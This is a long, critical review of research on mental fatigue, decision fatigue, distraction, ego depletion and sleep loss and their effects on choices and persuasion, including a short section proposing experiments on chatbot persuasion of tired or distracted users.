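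Participants did two tasks in which a new letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one, the letter's colour determined whether they had to classify it as vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. In the other, they judged whether it matched an earlier letter. For 24 participants, the colour changed often and the letter to match was three steps back. For the other 16, the colour rarely changed and they compared each letter only with the one before. Both groups spent the same hours on the same kinds of task, so time alone cannot explain a difference between them.

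After every 24 letters, participants made four choices between a small reward on easy terms and €50 on harder terms. The harder terms were a wait, half an hour of further mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of getting nothing. The researchers had adjusted the small rewards so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time. Over the day, the group with the hard tasks increasingly chose the small rewards, while the group with the easy tasks did not. The groups' trends differed significantly (p = 0.02), for waiting and for both kinds of effort but not for risk.

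Ordinary signs of fatigue did not reveal the shift. Both groups stayed above 80% correct on the letter tasks, and their accuracy declined slightly, by amounts that did not differ measurably. Both also reported growing tired at about the same rate. An app that tracked mistakes or asked users whether they were tired would have missed the change in the hard-task group.

That group's pupils also began to widen less during the choices, which suggests that the participants were putting in less effort, although they did not choose any faster. By the end of the day they had more glutamate, a chemical messenger, in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in cognitive control. Wiehler and colleagues propose that the build-up makes this region harder to use. Even if this explanation is wrong, the study still found a shift in choices.

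They also report that in an earlier day-long experiment by their laboratory, people increasingly preferred immediate rewards to larger, later ones, again only after hard tasks. Endurance athletes who had overtrained showed the same preference. These results support one another, but they all come from one research group. A simple comparison of groups of 24 and 16 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about d = 0.9 or larger. Measuring each person repeatedly makes the design more sensitive, but the size of the effect will remain uncertain until other laboratories repeat the protocol with more people.

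*Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* reports a shorter experiment, in which one group did 60 to 90 minutes of taxing work while the other watched relaxing videos. Both groups made choices about uncertain gains and losses before and afterwards. Fatigue made preferences less stable, whereas Wiehler and colleagues found no change in choices about risk and no loss of consistency. More random choices could help a seller whose offer most rested people refuse, because random errors would turn more refusals into acceptances than the reverse.

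### Judges before lunch

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually study *decision fatigue*. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of effortful decision-making builds up. The best-known example comes from parole hearings. Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took breaks for a morning snack and lunch.

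The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of the day and just after each break, and the rate then fell to nearly zero before the next break. Refusals kept things as they were and took less work. They lasted 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. Danziger and colleagues concluded that mentally depleted judges fall back on the easy default.

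Their conclusion holds only if the order of cases was unrelated to the prisoners' chances of parole. They argued that it was, because the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived and the judge chose when to take breaks without knowing the details of the next case. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined 227 more decisions and interviewed lawyers and a judge from a parole panel. They found that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. If those prisoners are less likely to get parole, approvals will decline through each session even when the judge is not tired. The original researchers ran new analyses in response and still found an effect.

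In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2023) used simulations to argue that the study overestimates the effect. Collins explains in *The “effect is too large” heuristic* that the simulated judge takes a break if the next case looks too long for the time left. Favourable rulings take longer, so short refusals fill the end of each session, and this alone produced a drop in favourable rulings about as large as the real one. But a real judge would have to guess a case's length in advance, and Danziger and colleagues report that the judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared.

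The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* rejects the fatigue explanation, arguing that no psychological mechanism could have so large an effect. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of about 2, as large as the height difference between men and women. The multi-lab study with 30 to 40 minutes of demanding work found a d of about 0.3. Fatigue may still explain some of the drop, but these data cannot show how much. Writers on AI in law nevertheless cite hungry judges as a reason to use automated decision aids. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, criticises this because the effect is doubtful.

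### Prescriptions later in the day

Medical records contain far more decisions than the rulings of eight judges. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Linder and colleagues in which primary care doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as their shift went on. Decision fatigue is a plausible explanation, because writing a prescription is easier than persuading a patient that she doesn't need one.

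In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation better by predicting that some prescriptions would rise and others would fall. If doctors increasingly make the easy choice, they should prescribe more of the drugs patients ask for and fewer preventive drugs, which they have to remember and explain. The researchers analysed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian general practitioners, adjusting for characteristics of the doctors, patients and visits. They then repeated the analysis on 234,219 consultations from an earlier period.

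| Drug | Prediction | Change in odds after 15 more patients | Same result in the earlier period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | More | Up 9% | Yes |
| Opioids | More | No clear change | Yes |
| Benzodiazepines (for anxiety and insomnia) | More | Down 6% | No |
| Statins (to prevent heart disease) | Fewer | Down about a fifth | Yes |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fewer | Down 25% | Yes |

Three of the five predictions came true in both periods, but the changes were small. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in about 12% of consultations, so a 9% increase in the odds means roughly one more prescription per hundred consultations. On the d scale, the antibiotic effect is about 0.05, and the declines in preventive drug prescribing are about 0.13 and 0.16.

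The mix of patients may also have changed during the day. The records did not show which appointments patients had booked ahead. Someone with a sore throat may take a same-day slot in the afternoon, while someone due for a cholesterol review may book a morning weeks in advance. That would lead to more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer statin prescriptions later in the day even if doctors never tired. Doctors running late may also prescribe differently because of time pressure. The antibiotic rate rose most between the first five patients and the next five, which is early for accumulated fatigue to have an effect. However, Maier and colleagues suggest that doctors may quickly lose the motivation to argue with patients.

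Gutman and colleagues did not find the antibiotic trend in two million consultations by 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics. Their antibiotic analysis included only patients with upper respiratory infections, so a changing mix of illnesses is less likely to have distorted the result. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% of these patients between 8 and 9 a.m. and to 8.8% between 4 and 5 p.m., with no consistent trend in between. Over the same period, the share of all patients given sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0%, and the share sent to the emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0%.

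Gutman and colleagues attribute the changes in sick leave and referrals to decision fatigue. But if tired doctors give patients antibiotics because it is easier than refusing, one might expect them to give soldiers more sick leave too. Gutman and colleagues suggest that refusing sick leave is easier in an army because it suits the organisation. This may be true, but if researchers are free to decide which choice is easy, they can attribute almost any trend to decision fatigue. Another possible explanation is that soldiers who wake up ill come to the clinic in the morning.

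### Two studies of nurses on the telephone

Telephone advice lines are closer to an experiment, since nurses don't choose their callers. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline. The odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see someone the same day, the most cautious decision, rose by 5.5% with each call since her last break. From just after one break to just before the next, the odds rose by 49% on average, or about d = 0.2. Hours since the start of the shift had no clear effect, so if fatigue caused the rise, a short rest removed it.

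Andersson and colleagues ran the most careful test so far, using 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses on a Swedish advice line. It was a *registered report*, meaning that a journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. One of them, Emil Persson, had earlier found that the share of patients whom surgeons scheduled for an operation fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift, so the team had no obvious reason to want a null result.

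The researchers had explored an earlier set of 203,100 calls to find a good measure of fatigue, and they rejected time of day. In the new data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. This rise could reflect a change in the callers rather than tiredness in the nurses, because people call about different problems at different hours and can no longer go to an ordinary clinic in the evening.

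Andersson and colleagues held the time of day constant by comparing nurses who were working at the same time. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap between one and five in the afternoon, when calls are assigned to nurses on both shifts essentially at random. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls on average, against 0.6 hours and about 4 calls for the afternoon nurses. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break, within busy stretches of work. In both comparisons, they tested whether tired nurses gave higher urgency ratings and whether, as the formula predicts, they more often chose their default, the rating each nurse most often gave for that type of complaint.

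| Comparison | Urgency rating, d (95% interval) | Odds ratio for choosing the personal default (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) |
| Before a break against after it | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |

Andersson and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable under no effect of fatigue as under the predicted effect.

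These Bayes factors exaggerate the evidence against a very small effect. A Bayes factor depends on which effects the researchers consider possible, and their models allowed for enormous ones. The standard deviation they assumed for the effect was 10, although the urgency scale runs only from 0 to 4. Compared with that alternative, "no effect" fits the data much better even if the true effect is d = 0.05. If the alternative is instead an effect of around d = 0.2, the size the study aimed to detect, a rough recalculation from the published estimates gives factors of about 11 and 15 in favour of no effect around breaks, but only 2.4 for defaults at the shift change and about 1 for urgency. The intervals in the table are a better guide. They rule out effects above about d = 0.1, and therefore anything like the drop in the surgeons' decisions, but not the smallest effects in the Australian data.

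### Can the positive and null findings both be right?

Maier and colleagues' 2025 review of 82 healthcare studies found a significant decision-fatigue effect in 45% of the quantitative tests, far more than chance alone would produce. But real changes in the patients during the day also produce significant results, and in a large dataset even a trivial change is enough. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence that fatigue caused the results. The review also found that researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it poorly, which leaves them free to choose the measure that fits their hypothesis.

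Much of the apparent conflict between the studies shrinks when their effect sizes and designs are compared. The largest effects come from studies in which the cases may have changed as the decision-maker tired. When Andersson and colleagues removed most of that problem, an effect of d = 0.05 or less remained, about the size of the Australian antibiotic effect. Both results may reflect a real fatigue effect of this size.

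The two helpline studies are harder to reconcile. The Scottish nurses became more cautious before breaks, and the Swedish nurses did not, although the Swedish study could have detected an effect as large as the Scottish one. The Swedish nurses used software that guided their assessment, which may have protected them from fatigue. Some of the Scottish effect could also come from when nurses take breaks. If they tend to rest after a difficult call, cautious decisions will cluster just before breaks even if fatigue has not built up. The Swedish result deserves more weight because the researchers fixed their analysis in advance.

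The findings of the day-long laboratory experiments can be right even if the Swedish nurses were unaffected. A nurse assessing chest pain has training, software and a strong reason to get the answer right. Wiehler and colleagues' participants also stayed accurate on the letter tasks, which had right answers. They changed only in choices that were a matter of preference, where the researchers had made the two options about equally attractive. In such choices, a small increase in reluctance to make an effort can change which option a person picks without making the choice a mistake.

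Deciding in the evening whether to watch one more video or buy a cheap subscription is more like those choices than like triage. After a hard day, a person may be more inclined to take an immediate reward, or to leave a subscription running because cancelling it takes effort. The same reluctance to make an effort could protect her from an offer that requires filling in a long form. A seller who wanted to exploit mental fatigue would therefore do best to make it easy to buy and hard to cancel.

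## Distraction, mental load and the ability to argue back

The woman who sees the subscription offer may be watching a video at the same time. This kind of cognitive load can affect persuasion more directly than the other conditions because it acts at the moment when she would be arguing back. Ego depletion can affect her answer only if the effect of an earlier effort lasts until the offer arrives.

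### How a second task could change someone's mind

A listener who is willing and able to think about a message compares each claim with what she already knows and produces thoughts of her own. Some support the message ("that would save me money"), and others are counterarguments ("I would forget to cancel"). According to the *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed, her attitude then depends mainly on these thoughts. If she thinks little, her attitude depends more on *peripheral cues*, such as a pleasant voice or the sheer number of arguments.

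To argue against a claim, a person has to keep it in mind, remember something that contradicts it and apply that knowledge before the next claim arrives. A second task that competes for the same attention leaves less time and memory for this, so the person produces fewer counterarguments.

This seems to imply that distraction always helps the persuader, but a second task also cuts the production of favourable thoughts. Suppose she has N thoughts about a message and a share p of them are favourable. Her net support for the message is the number of favourable thoughts minus the number of unfavourable ones:

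Np − N(1 − p) = N(2p − 1)

If load reduces the number of thoughts to kN, where k is between 0 and 1, and leaves the mix unchanged, her net support changes by

−(1 − k) × N(2p − 1)

The change is positive if p is below one half and negative if p is above it. Researchers call arguments *weak* if they mostly provoke counterarguments and *strong* if they mostly provoke agreement. Load should therefore make weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. With ten thoughts and a load that halves them, the numbers are:

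| Arguments | Favourable and unfavourable thoughts without load | Net | Favourable and unfavourable thoughts under load | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (p = 0.2) | 2 and 8 | −6 | 1 and 4 | −3 |
| Strong (p = 0.8) | 8 and 2 | +6 | 4 and 1 | +3 |

Two other explanations of distraction's effect predict instead that it would make both strong and weak arguments more persuasive. One is that load simply makes people more agreeable. The other is *effort justification*, the idea that people who struggle to hear a message through a distraction convince themselves that it was worth hearing. Poor comprehension is harder to rule out, because someone who missed half the arguments would also respond less to their quality. The second task therefore has to be light enough for people to follow the message.

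### What the distraction experiments found

In 1964 Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played fraternity members a speech attacking fraternities. Some watched the speaker, while others watched an amusing, unrelated silent film. In some samples, the film group was more persuaded. The audience had plenty of objections to this speech, so the film may have worked by disrupting their counterarguments. But the result also fits effort justification, in which people agree more with a message because they worked harder to follow it.

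Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock separated the two explanations in 1976 by varying the strength of the arguments. Students listened to a weak or strong message about tuition fees at their university while recording where on a screen an X flashed. When the X flashed more often, and so distracted them more, the weak message became more persuasive and the strong one less persuasive. The thoughts that students listed afterwards changed accordingly. Effort justification cannot explain why distraction made the strong message less persuasive.

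Researchers classify arguments as "weak" or "strong" by testing which ones provoke objections, so a false claim counts as strong if the audience cannot think of a reply. Distraction should then make that claim less persuasive. By the same logic, distraction may help someone whose case is sound but seems implausible.

*The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, found that distraction did not increase persuasion when the topic was a *cultural truism*, a belief people almost never hear disputed. People have had no practice defending such beliefs, so they may have few counterarguments for a distraction to disrupt. A distraction that was too mild would also have produced this result, and the thesis recommends a test on a disputed topic.

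The effect of load may also end soon after the load does. In a later experiment, distracted participants based their attitudes more on their current emotions. When the researchers gave people more time to think about the message, distraction no longer changed how much argument quality mattered, and emotions mattered less. If this holds for online offers, the woman could protect herself by finishing her video and then rereading the offer, but she would lose that protection if the offer had a countdown timer.

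Sellers can also create the mental load themselves. In the *disrupt-then-reframe* technique, a seller says something confusing, for example that a pack of cards costs 300 pennies, then adds that this is three dollars and a bargain. The technique has increased sales of Christmas cards and note cards. The usual explanation is that the odd price interrupts the buyer's counterarguing just as they hear the word "bargain". The buyer is more susceptible for a few seconds, and this does not depend on how tired they are.

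Posture may also matter. In-Mind's *Embodied Persuasion* describes a 1983 experiment by Petty and colleagues in which people lying down responded differently to strong and weak arguments, while people standing up did not. Someone reading her phone in bed might therefore read more critically than someone standing on a train. A single old experiment is too little to rely on, but late-night use combines several conditions, and not all of them necessarily make people easier to persuade.

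### Do people believe first and reject later?

Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed that mental load interferes at an even earlier stage. In a view he attributed to Descartes, people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it. In another, which he attributed to Spinoza, people believe a statement as part of understanding it, and rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. If Spinoza was right, someone interrupted before that step will still believe the statement. Load should then make people mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse.

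Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested this asymmetry in 1990. Participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", and a signal then showed whether each one was true or false. On some trials they also had to press a button when they heard a tone. Later they were more likely to remember a false statement as true if the tone had interrupted them, but no more likely to remember a true one as false.

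In 1993, Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone tested a decision with higher stakes. Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false, and then proposed a prison term. The false statements, which made the crime seem either worse or milder, had more influence when participants also had to watch for a particular digit while reading. These participants proposed about 11 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and about 6 when they made it seem milder. Without the second task, the difference was about one year.

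Later experiments showed that this does not happen with every kind of statement. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov pointed out in 2005 that people learn almost nothing from being told that a monishna is not a star. When they used statements that people could learn something from even when told they were false, load no longer produced the bias. Tobias Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that people quickly rejected statements that contradicted their knowledge, even under load.

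Marion Vorms and colleagues tested the theory most directly in 2022, when they published a preregistered replication of the Hopi experiment with an added range of plausible and implausible statements. Interrupted participants tended to treat the implausible ones as false, contrary to the bias towards "true" that Gilbert had found. If people always began by believing what they understood, plausibility could not have made this difference.

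These results fit a simpler account, in which people quickly guess whether a statement is true and correct the guess if they have time. They base the guess on how plausible the statement is, and they usually guess "true" because most of what they hear is true. Mental load keeps them from correcting the guess. On this account, load does little to make people believe an absurd claim, but it makes them more likely to believe a plausible falsehood about something they know little about, such as the claim that most subscribers earn back the fee within a month.

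### False headlines under load and time pressure

Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested the same idea in a study published in 2020 by showing Americans true and false political headlines. Participants first judged each headline within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, and then judged it again with no time limit and no second task. With time to think, they believed the false headlines less, even those that suited their own politics, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed.

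Mubashir Sultan and colleagues (2022) varied time pressure alone and found a somewhat different pattern. Time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones but didn't change their general tendency to answer "true".

Made-up numbers show how the two patterns differ. Suppose people with enough time accept 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. If load raises only belief in falsehoods, they might accept 70% and 40%. If load makes them worse at telling true from false without changing how inclined they are to accept headlines in general, they might accept 65% and 35%. In the second case, true headlines lose as much acceptance as false ones gain, which resembles the distraction experiments, in which strong arguments lost some of their force.

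The headline studies used far more people than the classic experiments and measured belief in real misinformation, so they are better evidence that hurried or divided attention makes people worse judges. We can learn less from them about persuasion, because a headline is a single claim and the researchers asked participants to judge its accuracy. The woman with the video may never ask herself whether the offer's claims are true. Bago and colleagues also combined load with time pressure, so their study cannot show how much load alone would affect her if she could read at her own pace.

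### Persuasion after a depleting task

Depletion affects persuasion only if an earlier act of self-control leaves an after-effect, the after-effect lasts until the message arrives, and it impairs the thinking that produces counterarguments. The person must also be someone who would otherwise have argued back.

Schmeichel, Vohs and Baumeister (2003), in *Intellectual Performance and Ego Depletion*, found that participants who had first controlled their attention or emotions did worse at logic and reasoning, extrapolation and a test of thoughtful reading. If this finding holds, depleted people should also be worse at spotting flaws in an argument.

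Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007) tested that prediction in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*. Participants did a task that either demanded self-control or did not, then read a message in favour of a policy they opposed. Those who had used self-control resisted the message less, mainly when its arguments were specious. This matches half of the pattern from the distraction experiments, the half in which weak arguments became more persuasive.

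Burkley (2008), in *The Role of Self-Control in Resistance to Persuasion*, reported four studies. In the first, resisting a persuasive message made people worse at a later self-control task, which suggests that arguing back takes self-control. In the second and third, depletion increased persuasion. In the fourth, the increase was particularly large for strong arguments, the opposite of what Wheeler and colleagues had found.

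The two results can be reconciled. Perhaps anyone can dismiss a poor argument, and only a good one takes enough effort to resist for depletion to matter. The good arguments in Burkley's study may still have provoked mostly objections, because the audience disliked the conclusion. But if depletion can make weak arguments more persuasive in one study and strong ones in another, and the difference is explained only afterwards, the two studies do not confirm each other. Each would need a replication that specified in advance which arguments depletion should make more persuasive. Both studies also belong to the literature that critics suspect of publication bias, and both appear in *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, the list of studies behind Hagger's 2010 meta-analysis.

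A Brazilian team trying to explain why people fall for scams tested both factors together. In its first experiment, 128 volunteers, mostly students, did a letter-crossing task like the one Vohs and colleagues used, in two rounds of up to five minutes. They then read strong or weak arguments for a compulsory exam at the end of every degree. The strong arguments worked better, but depletion had no significant effect on attitudes and did not change the influence of argument quality. A second experiment, with 67 volunteers, did not test depletion.

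This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 62 people in each depletion group, the experiment had about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3. The researchers did not check whether the letter task had depleted anyone, and only about a fifth of the participants opposed the exam at the start, so most had little reason to argue back. The messages were also not scams. The experiment counts against a large effect, and it shows that the pattern Wheeler and colleagues reported does not appear reliably in small samples.

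*When attitudes and habits don't correspond* (Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood, 2018) reports the most detailed tests, which measured what people did as well as what they thought. In three studies, students in Israel spent up to six minutes copying a text. The depletion group copied an English paragraph with their non-dominant hand, leaving out every space and "e". The control group copied a paragraph in Hebrew, their first language, without these restrictions. Everyone in the first and third studies, and half of the participants in the second, then received a persuasive message.

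| Sample | Message | Attitudes of depleted people, compared with the control group | Behaviour of depleted people, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 students | Four-minute video for a vegan diet | More favourable to veganism (d = 0.45) | 48% chose a meal at a vegan restaurant, against 52% |
| 104 students, half of whom saw the message | Six-minute video about kindness | More favourable to helping others (8.1 against 7.3 on a nine-point scale) | Gave 2.9 of their 15 shekels to student research, against 4.8 |
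| 137 students | Dietitian's article on the dangers of sugar | Less favourable to sugar (d = 0.49) | 67% chose a sugary drink, against 58%, a difference that chance could explain |

In all three studies, depleted people agreed more with the message but did not act on it more. In the second study, they gave significantly less money. Itzchakov and colleagues explain this by habit. In the third study, depleted people chose drinks they described as more habitual. Among people who picked a sugary drink, the strength of the habit predicted how much they drank only if they were depleted. This fits the effort-cost theory of mental fatigue, which predicts that fatigued people drift towards defaults. A woman who habitually dismisses offers might come to think better of the subscription and still dismiss it.

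There are two reasons to be cautious about the attitude results. First, the significant differences in attitude appeared in samples of 98, 52 (the students who saw the kindness video) and 137. If the true effect were d = 0.45, all three would reach significance only about one time in six, and at d = 0.3 about one time in forty. Three significant results out of three are therefore surprising unless the true effect is larger than d = 0.45 or other attempts went unpublished. Second, typing in a second language with the wrong hand, as the copying task required, could have annoyed people or made them glad to watch a video, and either could affect their attitudes without any loss of self-control.

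Earlier experiments had found that depleted people complied more with requests, such as donating to charity. Itzchakov and colleagues suggest that their results differed because a live person applied pressure in the earlier work, while the request in their own study appeared on a screen. An app that shows an offer is more like the on-screen request. A chatbot that keeps asking may be somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from these studies.

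People with depleted self-control can still resist persuasion. In one set of experiments, people with low self-control used simple cues, such as a disclaimer on an advertisement or a sign that others had refused, as a reason to resist. In another, depleted people who were warned in advance of a persuasion attempt resisted as well as people who were not depleted. The researchers think the forewarned participants had saved some of their strength. A label reading "advertisement" might therefore help a tired reader more than a list of facts that she would have to think about.

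In *Are you in for the long run?*, a student thesis from the University of Twente, Boom found that attitudes formed under depletion weakened once participants had recovered, especially if a simple cue had helped to persuade them. But the formerly depleted participants still favoured the proposal more than those who had not been depleted, and were willing to distribute more letters for it. A purchase is harder to reverse than an attitude, so when a seller asks for payment may matter more than when the buyer is persuaded.

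Taken together, the depletion studies do not support the idea of a period of susceptibility that a designer could rely on. In the multi-lab studies, similar brief tasks had an effect of only about d = 0.07 on later self-control, yet some of the depletion studies report effects on attitudes six times as large. None of the multi-lab studies measured persuasion, so a real effect on attitudes remains possible. A convincing test would need about 1,400 people, roughly ten times the largest sample here, to detect an effect of d = 0.3 that appears with weak arguments and disappears with strong ones. The most useful finding may be the gap between attitudes and actions, though it comes from the same small studies and needs the same scrutiny.

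The claim about mental load is stronger. It does not depend on an effect that lasts after the demanding task ends. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, as the theory predicted, and the headline studies found a related loss of judgement in large samples. The classic distraction experiments were small and preceded preregistration, so the size of the effect on real persuasion is still uncertain.

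### When an AI system does the persuading

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied mental load, fatigue or session length while an AI system tried to persuade people. Claims that chatbots are more persuasive when users are distracted or tired therefore extrapolate from studies of recorded speeches, printed messages and headlines.

These findings may not apply to chatbots, because a conversation differs from a fixed message. A user can stop to think before replying, which should weaken the effect of mental load, as extra time did in the distraction experiment. She can also state her objections, and the chatbot can answer them. If she is watching a video while she chats, she may raise fewer objections, but the chatbot has fewer chances to rebut them. Distraction could make a chatbot with good arguments less persuasive, since the user would have fewer favourable thoughts,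 but it could help one that relies on flattery or on the number of its claims.

An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to remember a long number, or not, while a chatbot argues for a position with strong or weak arguments. Another group would finish the memory task before talking to the chatbot. If only the people remembering a number during the conversation responded differently from those given no memory task, load would be the cause. If the group that had already finished the task also responded differently, that would be evidence of an after-effect.

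Studies need to randomize session length separately, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot for an hour are probably more interested in it than people who leave after five minutes, and they have also heard more arguments. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to 5 or 60 minutes of neutral conversation, then have the chatbot make the same short pitch to everyone and record what they think of the offer and whether they accept it.

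## Sleep loss: suggestibility, advice and impulsive choice

Unlike a distraction, a night without sleep could make the woman with the subscription offer easier to persuade all the next day. Most experiments keep volunteers awake for about 24 hours, so they lose far more sleep than people ordinarily lose through late-night use. Several report large effects on how readily people accept advice or comply with a request.

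### What a night without sleep does

The need for sleep builds with every hour awake and falls during sleep, while the body clock also makes people sleepier at some hours. Krizan and Curran (2024) write in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* that people who don't meet this need react more slowly and have lapses of attention. They also have more trouble holding information in mind and reasoning with it, and they prefer easier tasks and easier ways of doing them. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, cite a meta-analysis that found the most robust losses in attention and working memory. Counterarguing depends on both, so sleep loss could weaken it much as a second task does.

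Sleeping four to six hours a night for several nights also impaired thinking in experiments cited by Frenda, Patihis and colleagues in *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details*.

Researchers can verify sleep loss far more easily than ego depletion, so if a sleep experiment finds no effect, nobody can plausibly argue that the participants weren't tired. Häusser and colleagues had assistants watch the participants all night and checked their movements with wrist sensors. The next morning, the sleep-deprived group rated its mental fatigue at 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 1.7 for the rested group (d = 2.32). This means that a random sleep-deprived participant feels more fatigued than a random rested one about 95% of the time. In the multi-lab depletion study by Vohs and colleagues, the groups' fatigue ratings differed by only about d = 0.24.

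The method also has a weakness because participants know whether they have slept, and no placebo can substitute for sleep. Someone who expects to function badly after a sleepless night may do so because of that expectation.

### Taking more advice

Häusser and colleagues had 96 students estimate flight distances between European cities, such as Paris and Amsterdam. After each first guess, the students saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. They knew that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people for accuracy and the other 52nd. The good adviser's estimates were off by 16% on average and the mediocre adviser's by 55%. The researchers measured reliance on advice as

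weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A student who guessed 400 km, saw an estimate of 500 km and settled on 450 km gave the advice a weight of 50%. Overall, sleep-deprived students gave advice a weight of 43%, and rested students 34%.

Giving more weight to advice can be sensible when one's own judgement is worse. The sleep-deprived students' first guesses were off by 52% on average and the rested students' by 46%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If two people's errors are independent and not consistently too high or too low, the best weight to give the adviser's estimate is roughly e²/(e² + a²), where e is the person's own typical error and a is the adviser's. The table compares this rough ideal with what the students did.

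| | Rested | Sleep-deprived |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the good adviser | 47% | 53% |
| Rough ideal weight | 89% | 91% |
| Reduction in error after the good adviser's estimates | 20 points | 27 points |
| Weight given to the mediocre adviser | 22% | 34% |
| Rough ideal weight | 41% | 47% |
| Reduction in error after the mediocre adviser's estimates | 8 points | 5 points |

Reliance rose clearly only for the mediocre adviser (d = 0.78). The smaller rise for the good adviser (d = 0.32) could be due to chance. By the rough ideal, everyone took too little advice, and the sleep-deprived students were closer to the right amount. With the good adviser's help, their final estimates were as accurate as those of the rested students. Häusser and colleagues suggest that the sleep-deprived students took more advice to compensate for their impairment. That would fit an earlier result in Blagrove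 and Akehurst's *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory* (2000), in which people who had been awake for 29 to 50 hours underestimated how well they had done on reasoning tests, compared with rested people.

The extra weight tired students gave the mediocre adviser is harder to defend, because it brought no measurable gain in accuracy. Some of it may not have been reliance on advice, because the formula ignores the direction of a change. A student who guessed 400 km, saw 500 km and carelessly changed her answer to 350 km would also score 50%. If tired students revised their guesses more erratically, their scores would rise even without more trust in the adviser.

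Neither adviser was trying to mislead anyone, and the students knew how good each one was. A seller's errors all favour a sale, so averaging the seller's advice with one's own judgement does not cancel them out. If people weighted a biased adviser's estimates as they did in this experiment, an estimate 100 km too high would raise a rested person's answer by 22 km and a sleep-deprived person's by 34 km. But people may trust a seller less, and the experiment did not test whether they would still do so after a night without sleep.

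### Signing a false statement

*Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment closest to a hard sell, in which researchers asked people to agree to something untrue. They repeatedly warned 88 students never to press the Escape key because this could destroy the study's data. About a week after their first visit, half the students slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked each student to sign a statement that falsely accused them of pressing the key during the first visit.

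| | Rested (44 students) | Sleep-deprived (44 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 18% | 50% |
| Signed after one or two requests | 39% | 68% |

The odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times as high after a night without sleep (95% interval 1.7 to 11.8). This is a d of about 0.8 (0.3 to 1.4), so the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. Among the students who had refused once, 9 of 36 rested and 8 of 22 sleep-deprived students gave in when the request was repeated, a difference well within chance. Most of the gap between the groups had already appeared at the first request.

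The students had not simply failed to read the statement. That same morning they had gone through a list of laboratory activities that included false ones, such as drinking a beer. Only two people, one from each group, failed to spot the false activities, and excluding those two did not change the results.

It is less clear whether the signers believed the accusation. Krizan and Curran distinguish a suspect who confesses to end an exhausting situation from one who becomes convinced of his own guilt. Both give in to pressure, but only the second changes his mind. The students did not know the consequences of signing, and many may have seen it as the quickest way to get to bed. A tired user who taps "agree" to clear a screen is in a similar position. Someone who would have to pay a large sum or go to prison has much more reason to hold out.

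Sleep loss may also affect some people more than others. At the first visit, students had solved puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first. Sleep loss increased signing most among students who had given the tempting answers. Frenda and colleagues also report that very sleepy students were more likely to sign, and they recommend asking suspects how sleepy they are. But that analysis combined both groups, and the students who had been up all night were much sleepier, so it may only repeat the main result that sleep loss increased signing.

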